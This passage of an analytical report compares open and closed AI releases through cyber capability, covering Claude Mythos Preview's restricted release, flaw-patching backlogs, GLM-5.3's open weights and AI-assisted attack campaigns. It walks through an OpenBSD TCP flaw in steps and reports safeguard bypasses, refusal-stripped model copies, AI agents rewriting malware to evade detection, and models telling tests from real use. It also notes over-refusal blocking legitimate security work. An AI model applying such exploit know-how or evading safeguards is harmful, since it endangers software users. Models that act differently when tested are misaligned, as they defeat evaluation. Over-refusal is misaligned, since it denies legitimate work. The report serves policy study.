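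Outsiders mostly work on models much smaller than the ones that worry them, so the value of their research depends on whether small models share the faults of large ones. They did share emergent misalignment, which appeared in models with half a billion parameters and in GPT-4.1, and similar internal features accompanied it in several models. But its strength varied a lot between models, and OpenAI could not have predicted from a small model's score how badly GPT-4o would behave.

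The repair methods that Chen and colleagues' system found on small models also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but the leading models are far larger than that. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the largest of the small models in the main experiments. The result on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 does not show that repairs carry over from small models to much larger ones, because the AI researcher in that case developed new training data on the large model itself.

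Methods for finding faults may transfer less reliably between models. In Anthropic's original experiment, one trick made the flawed Claude model reveal something about the reward-model errors in 11.4% of attempts, but it almost never worked on the Llama version. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the Llama version somewhat differently, so its size and design may not be the reason. Either way, an auditor who had practised on the Claude model would have overestimated how well the trick worked on the Llama version.

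Some faults may not exist in small models. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests before release less reliable. Researchers who study only a model too weak to make that distinction cannot learn how a stronger one would behave when it does. Chen and colleagues note that a failure can be too minor in weak models for anyone to write a test for it, then become dangerous in a stronger successor.

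Models as large as Kimi K3 partly solve this problem for outsiders who can afford to run them, because their abilities are much closer to those of closed models. Time is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of repairs because each took half an hour of training on one processor. They expect some failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and they expect that researchers will need many such runs to observe them reliably. The companies that run their own agents for days at a time will have the most opportunities to see these failures and the most computing power to study them.

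## Claude Mythos Preview: restricting a model that finds software vulnerabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to offer it to the public, but let selected organisations use it so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything similar.

### Why Anthropic restricted the model

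Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model, so they could scan their own code and open-source code. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

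*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's reasoning. It compares the model with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but they also became a basic tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course, because developers will eventually use them to remove flaws before publishing code. They worry about the period before then, because software already in use contains many undiscovered flaws, and a general release would have let attackers start looking for them on the same day as defenders. Anthropic also expected such abilities to spread soon, so the restriction could give defenders only a temporary head start.

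Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a main reason for the restriction was Mythos Preview's ability to turn a flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, and to combine several into a complete attack. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

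Anthropic did not train the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general progress in coding and reasoning. This fits the earlier doubt about whether a developer could publish a strong coding model with its hacking ability filtered out.

### Flaws that reviewers had missed

The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

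The oldest flaw they found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It concerned TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, and it worked like this:

1. TCP numbers every byte it sends. The receiving computer can acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, so that the sender repeats only what is missing.
2. The sender keeps a list of gaps, the ranges that the receiver has not yet acknowledged. When an acknowledgement arrives, the sender deletes the gaps it fills and may add a new gap to the end of the list.
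3. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but did not check the start.
4. If one acknowledgement deleted the only gap and also required a new one, OpenBSD tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed.
5. This should have been impossible, because the range would have to start both below the gap and above every byte acknowledged so far. But OpenBSD compared byte numbers by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign. If an attacker chose a start about 2^31 away from the real data, both subtractions overflowed and both conditions came out true.

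An attacker could use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the error. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit. A flaw in FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, was much more serious. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that gave an attacker full control of a file server without a password.

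The closed model found flaws in code that anyone could have read for as long as the flaws were there, so these findings count against the strong form of Linus's law. They do not show that closed code is safer, since nobody ran the same search on comparable closed programs. Open code also made the search easier, because Anthropic could scan more than 1,000 open-source projects without asking their owners, while its work on closed software had to follow vendors' rules for outside researchers.

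### Simulated attacks on a company network

Most of these claims come from Anthropic, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

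A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer one was better at that attack. But it also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so another company already had a model that matched the April result.

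The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones because the model started with network access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### More flaws than maintainers could patch

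According to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' figures, because the partners keep the details secret until users have had time to install the fixes.

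Anthropic reported that, by that date, its own search of open-source code with Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real (90.6%) and that 1,094 were high or critical (62.4%). The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but its severity ratings were often too high.

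Very few of the reported flaws had patches. The table compares the totals that Anthropic's dashboard showed on May 22 with its totals for November 2. The May totals come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list that copied them from the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) continues to update.

| Open-source flaws of any severity | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
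|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Between the two dates, the total number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of patched flaws by about 3. The November figures cover all of Anthropic's models, so they do not show how much Mythos Preview contributed. A flaw counts as patched once the maintainers publish a fix, even if no one has installed it.

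Anthropic's models found possible flaws faster than people could review, report and fix them. By November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic had not yet reported many of the flaws the firms had confirmed, because it lacked the capacity. It sent 3,225 reports without independent review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

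In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks. By then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases and makes patching look faster than it is. Anthropic said the count was low partly because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, and because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

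Companies patched their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which, unlike Mythos Preview, is publicly available. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they were repairing their own software.

### Doubts about the figures

About five months into the programme, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's dashboard with its ledger, a public list with an entry for each flaw. He found 202 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers or others had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

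Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn entries, more than it listed as fixed. That evidence is weaker because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry may be withdrawn when someone edits the report and gives it a new entry, or when the flaw was already known. But Anthropic also admits there that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another, and it lowered three of its totals in November for this reason. Maintainers already short of time had presumably spent some of it on these duplicates.

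The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a similar experience. Of five findings Mythos Preview reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequence and one was a real vulnerability.

Bruce Schneier, the security specialist who signed Mozilla's statement on openness, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has partly answered the objection about trust by publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each finding. Others can use the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed its report, but only after it publishes the details.

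None of these doubts changes the main result, which is that a closed developer found flaws much faster than open-source projects could repair them. Even by Anthropic's own count, maintainers had patched about one in eight reported flaws by November. This is evidence against the claim, made by critics of closed development, that a small staff finds flaws too slowly. Having more people search with the same model would have added to the unpatched flaws unless those people also wrote patches.

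The value of the head start depends on how many flaws defenders repair before attackers have a comparable open-weight model. The 629 patched flaws are a benefit, as are the partners' repairs, though nobody has published how many there were. But a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn a known flaw into an exploit before most users had installed the fix. Once attackers have a model that can do the same, users who update slowly will be in more danger than before.

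### What open models could reproduce

Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE tested whether models that are free to download could match these results. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, on the FreeBSD flaw. All eight found it, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

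Fort gave the models an easier task than Mythos Preview had. He extracted the faulty function from FreeBSD, told the models that it handled network data and asked them to assess its security. Mythos Preview started with a whole program and had to decide where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same objection, and Fort says that his tests do not show that open models can find and exploit the flaw on their own.

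The OpenBSD flaw was harder, even with the relevant code isolated. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's function after the repair. Fort ran six of the models on both versions, three times each. All six found the flaw in the original every time. On the repaired version, only gpt-oss-120b correctly reported no flaw in all three runs, while three of the others reported one every time. Sound functions far outnumber flawed ones, so most of the alarms from a model that makes such errors would be false, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text. The model would be almost useless without some further check.

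Fort answers that the surrounding system matters more than the model. A good system chooses where to look, runs the program to confirm each suspicion and discards false alarms. AISLE operates such a system and can use many companies' models in it, so the conclusion suits its business. Two later tests offer evidence on whether he is right.

- **A search of about 50 files.** clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran AISLE's published software on the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw, with two open-weight models. Both appeared to miss it on the first run, though a second run led the tester to qualify that result.
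- **A purpose-built workflow.** In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a security researcher reports that he reproduced Anthropic's finds and discovered new flaws in widely used software. He used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well as GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from Z.AI.

The new flaws are stronger evidence than the reproductions of published finds, because anyone reproducing a find knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, and may build the search around that knowledge. Even so, the headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* is too strong, since the models in Fort's tests did not have to do the hardest part of the search.

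Open models also did less well at building exploits. Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for only about 304, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. When Fort described the problem to the smaller models, none suggested this solution. Several proposed other ways round the limit, which he did not test. He thinks Mythos Preview was ahead in this kind of invention, but adds that defenders need it less often than they need to find, sort and patch flaws.

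If he is right, the restriction hindered attackers more than defenders, which supports Anthropic's policy. The policy's weakness is that it also kept outside defenders from using the model to search for vulnerabilities and write patches. If a good system can make an open model search almost as well, restricting Mythos Preview prevented less misuse than Anthropic suggested, but it also took less away from outside defenders.

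### Who could and could not use it

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people, and that the new group includes suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, which about 200 had at the time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

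Anthropic sensibly chose partners by how much damage an attack on them could do, because one repair in Linux or Firefox protects millions of people who never see the model. But this left out organisations whose software only they use. Repairing Firefox doesn't fix a flaw in a hospital's own booking system. The hospital could use a public model, but safeguards against hacking sometimes block legitimate security work. Anthropic created a separate programme to lift some of these restrictions for verified professionals, and on October 6 it expanded the programme to three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

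The restriction may also have failed to keep unauthorized users out. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems, and that it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

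If the report is accurate, a group that wasn't on the list of approved users got access on the first day, without a sophisticated attack. The consequences would have been much worse if the group had taken the model's weights. Because the group was using the model on servers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, Anthropic could cut off access once it found out.

### The export order of June 12

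A developer's control over a closed model also gives governments a way to shut it off. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, and the related Claude Mythos 5. On June 12 it received a US government order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

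The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

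The concern arose from a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

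On June 26 the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Customers had lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of how other people had used it.

That risk supports the critics' case, as part of the harm from concentrated control. A company that had built its security checks around Fable 5 had to replace the model overnight, and a foreign customer had no assurance that it would come back. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers does not depend on the supplier in this way, and although a government can forbid them to use the model, it cannot switch it off.

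Supporters of closed development can cite the same events. Outside researchers found a weakness in the safeguards, and Anthropic could withdraw the model and repair it for all users, which would have been impossible with published weights. The order was still crude, because it cut off defenders along with possible attackers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

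## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: releasing weights with strong hacking ability

Z.ai, the Chinese company that helped write the framework for open-weight releases, made the opposite choice from Anthropic and published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. That model was about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of February. In August Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits.

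### The two releases

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, within days of the US order that cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5. The model's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell it, and Z.ai advertised "no regional limits", as SemiAnalysis notes.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it let customers of its coding service use the model but held back the weights. It had made the model by giving the base model of GLM-5.2 much more practice on long programming and security tasks, with rewards for success. Z.ai wrote in the model card that GLM-5.3's cyber ability had "developed faster than we expected". It wanted about two more weeks to run safety tests with selected security partners and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.ai, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly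 citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

Z.ai still planned to release the model. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should not depend on a few closed providers for advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects and to give only verified users access to the most sensitive functions. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Of its new safeguards, only the trained refusals are in the weights, so request screening and monitoring do not cover copies that people run themselves.

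Z.ai published the weights in late August, on August 28 according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) and August 25 according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. By September 2, people had downloaded the model 94,403 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, 441,348 times. The larger model's licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to undergo a safety review by Z.ai before they sell access to it. Smaller hosting companies need no review, and a criminal would ignore the licence.

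On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public ledger of flaws that its models had found. After experts reviewed the findings and duplicates were removed, the total was 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Of these, Z.ai had disclosed 53, about 2%, and kept the rest secret while it notified the projects. My Big Plunge reports that 1,097 of the flaws were of medium to high severity, while Axios reports that more than 1,000 were high or critical.

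Outsiders could not check most of Z.ai's list or most of Anthropic's. Anthropic's dashboard showed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by November 2, after a longer search. If Z.ai's count is roughly right, a company can search for flaws on a large scale before it publishes a model's weights. But two weeks is far too short for volunteers to repair thousands of flaws, given how slowly they patched the ones Anthropic reported.

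### Which scores outsiders have checked

Z.ai ran the hacking tests of GLM-5.3 itself. Other organisations tested its general and programming ability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic model | Who tested GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw from a description and the code | 77.2% | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench: progress towards an exploit for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
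| ExploitGym: exploits completed out of 869, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Z.ai |
| Intelligence Index: general ability, August version | 53 | 60 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierSWE: long programming projects | 5th | 2nd | Fable 5: 1st | Proximal |

GLM-5.3's CyberGym score led to headlines that it had overtaken Anthropic's best model at finding vulnerabilities. Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) points out that the test mainly measures whether a model can reproduce a flaw someone has already described. Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, which is harder. GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym was also only 0.7 percentage points.

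The comparison of scores has another weakness. Z.ai lists only GLM-5.3 and two other Chinese models as ones it tested on ExploitGym, so its figures for American models presumably come from other people's tests, as noze observes. Z.ai also calculated the time limits from each model's usual speed instead of using clock time.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also ran ExploitBench, which allows a partial check of Z.ai's scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 24.4% and 40.0% in Z.ai's table. Z.ai's figures are slightly higher but close, which makes its 54.4% for GLM-5.3 more believable. For comparison, CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

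Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 flaws and counted only complete exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is too small to show which was better. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of free competitors, but the result agrees with what Z.ai, which has different interests, had reported about its own model.

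GLM-5.3 therefore added more to the risk from existing open models than its CyberGym score suggests. In July, American and British government testers had tried Kimi K3, then a leading open-weight model, on the 41 flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. The article took Kimi K3's failure as a sign that people might be more alarmed about open models than the threat warrants. Anthropic's later test weakens that reading because GLM-5.3 completed exploits for some of the same flaws, though it probably remained well behind the best closed models.

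### How the open-closed gap is measured

To measure the open-closed gap, researchers give an open model and a series of older closed models the same tests. They find the closed model with a similar score and count the months between the two release dates.

In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first measurement of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for specialists with ten years' experience. It also ran each model ten times on the simulated 32-step attack it had used for Mythos Preview.

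| Test | Open model | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

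AISI summarised the gap as 4 to 7 months, a range that excludes DeepSeek's weak result on the simulated network. In internal tests, it had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attack on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM $6.12. Someone could run about 70 attacks with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but extra attempts help little if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step.

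AISI lists several limits to its study. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It trusts the network results less than those from the short tasks, since it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It based the costs on the developers' advertised prices. AISI also cannot predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

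CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. To compare models across several tests, CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, if one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91% of the time.

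The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. CAISI reports these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: public test of science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| PortBench: unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

All three models answer nearly all the science questions correctly, so that test doesn't distinguish them. GLM-5.2 is far behind on the unpublished test, whose answers could not have been in anyone's training data. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this test.

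Indexes of general ability can make the gap look shorter. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed by about three months on average. That average covers several years and every kind of task, so it is consistent with the six months that CAISI found for one model. It would be a poor guide to hacking ability, which both governments measured directly.

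Release dates also understate the gap, because a closed developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before announcing it.

### Why closure wears off

A competitor can catch up with a closed model by training one independently, distilling the closed model (training on its answers) or stealing its weights.

Independent training is the hardest to prevent. Within about a month, OpenAI had a model that matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's simulated network. Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 suggests that strong hacking ability does not require a new base model. When a model practises building exploits, a program can check each one and reward those that work, so the model can improve without seeing a rival's answers. Z.ai did not disclose its training data, so outsiders cannot confirm that it relied on this method alone.

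Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They did not prove it, and Z.ai did not reply to a request for comment. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was weaker at hacking than both of those models, which is consistent with distillation because a distilled model often falls short of its source. But a model trained independently could also be weaker.

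Restricted access makes distillation harder because fewer people can collect a model's answers, but it may not prevent distillation entirely. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models.

Theft of a closed developer's model would end the developer's lead at once, but no case had been publicly documented by December 2025. So independent training, and possibly distillation, better explain the shrinking gap.

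Mythos Preview's lead in exploit building lasted less than five months, from its announcement on April 7 to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. An open-weight model that came close on one important test was released less than three months after that prediction.

Those months were useful but short. Around the time GLM-5.3's weights appeared, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in open-source software. Its partners had also fixed an unknown but probably larger number in their own products. Thousands of reported flaws were still open. Each patch that users installed before September protects them from anyone who later finds the same flaw with GLM-5.3, but the delay did not protect them from flaws that nobody fixed.

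Although the protection is temporary for each model, closed developers keep releasing stronger ones. If the gap stays at about five months, attackers who rely on open models will have roughly the abilities that the best closed models had five months earlier. Defenders benefit from this only if they can use the newer models, and most of them could not use Mythos Preview.

### Warnings about GLM-5.3

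OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on August 17, before its weights were public, by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He was speaking for a competitor, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier. Neither fact affects whether he was right, but his short post offers no evidence that can be checked.

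On September 29, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It describes GLM-5.3 as the model Anthropic had expected when it restricted Mythos Preview, one that can build complete exploits on its own and that anyone can download. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

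In tests on real software in isolated environments, GLM-5.3 worked with researchers to find several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combine them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

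The second result matters more to ordinary users because attackers can exploit a known flaw before everyone has installed the patch. Anthropic had already observed this danger with Mythos Preview, but closed development had delayed it.

Copies of the model with the refusals removed soon appeared. Anthropic made one for its own tests and found that the copy could still do most of the model's normal work.

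Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they accept that the model also helps defenders. They did not measure how much attackers had gained in practice. Their researchers were skilled, and some tests began with known flaws, so the results do not show what a beginner could do. On a harder test made by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in only 4 of 100 tasks, though GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

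Other testers had found the same pattern in GLM-5.2. CAISI sent it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used published tricks to get round the refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without stating a bad purpose. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

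The size of the larger model, GLM-5.3, limits who can run it privately. It has 753 billion parameters, and Cornelißen puts the minimum memory for running it at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups. A lone criminal could still rent a suitable machine or pay someone else to run an altered copy.

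### Attacks with closed and open models

Most of the detailed public evidence of AI-assisted hacking concerns closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group had set up Claude to do most of the work, with people stepping in at a few points, and broke into a small number of its targets.

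According to Anthropic, this way of working had spread by September 2026 to every kind of attacker the company investigated. Its report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and two of them show how much people could do with a closed model.

- **Espionage.** A group whose methods and targets pointed to the Russian state went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until they no longer did. The group stole a drone maker's software, read diplomats' mail and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.
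- **Extortion.** People whom Anthropic linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters stole data and threatened to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and used its systems to reach the data of about 200 customers. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all of the work and collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

Closed access did not prevent serious misuse. Anthropic writes that it disrupted every operation it describes, but in several the attackers had already taken the data. Some of the criminals used a stolen access key to a commercial AI service for about three weeks, which shows that banning an account does not always stop the person behind it.

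The report also offers some support for restriction. Every hacking case involved Anthropic's ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The stronger safeguards may have worked, or Anthropic may have failed to detect some misuse.

Public reports of hacking with open models are fewer and vaguer. In August the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. This does not establish that they used an open-weight model, because an open-source agent is a program that gives a model tools and instructions, and it can run on a closed model. Anthropic mentions one open-source agent, PentAGI, as a way for anyone to copy the methods of the November 2025 campaign.

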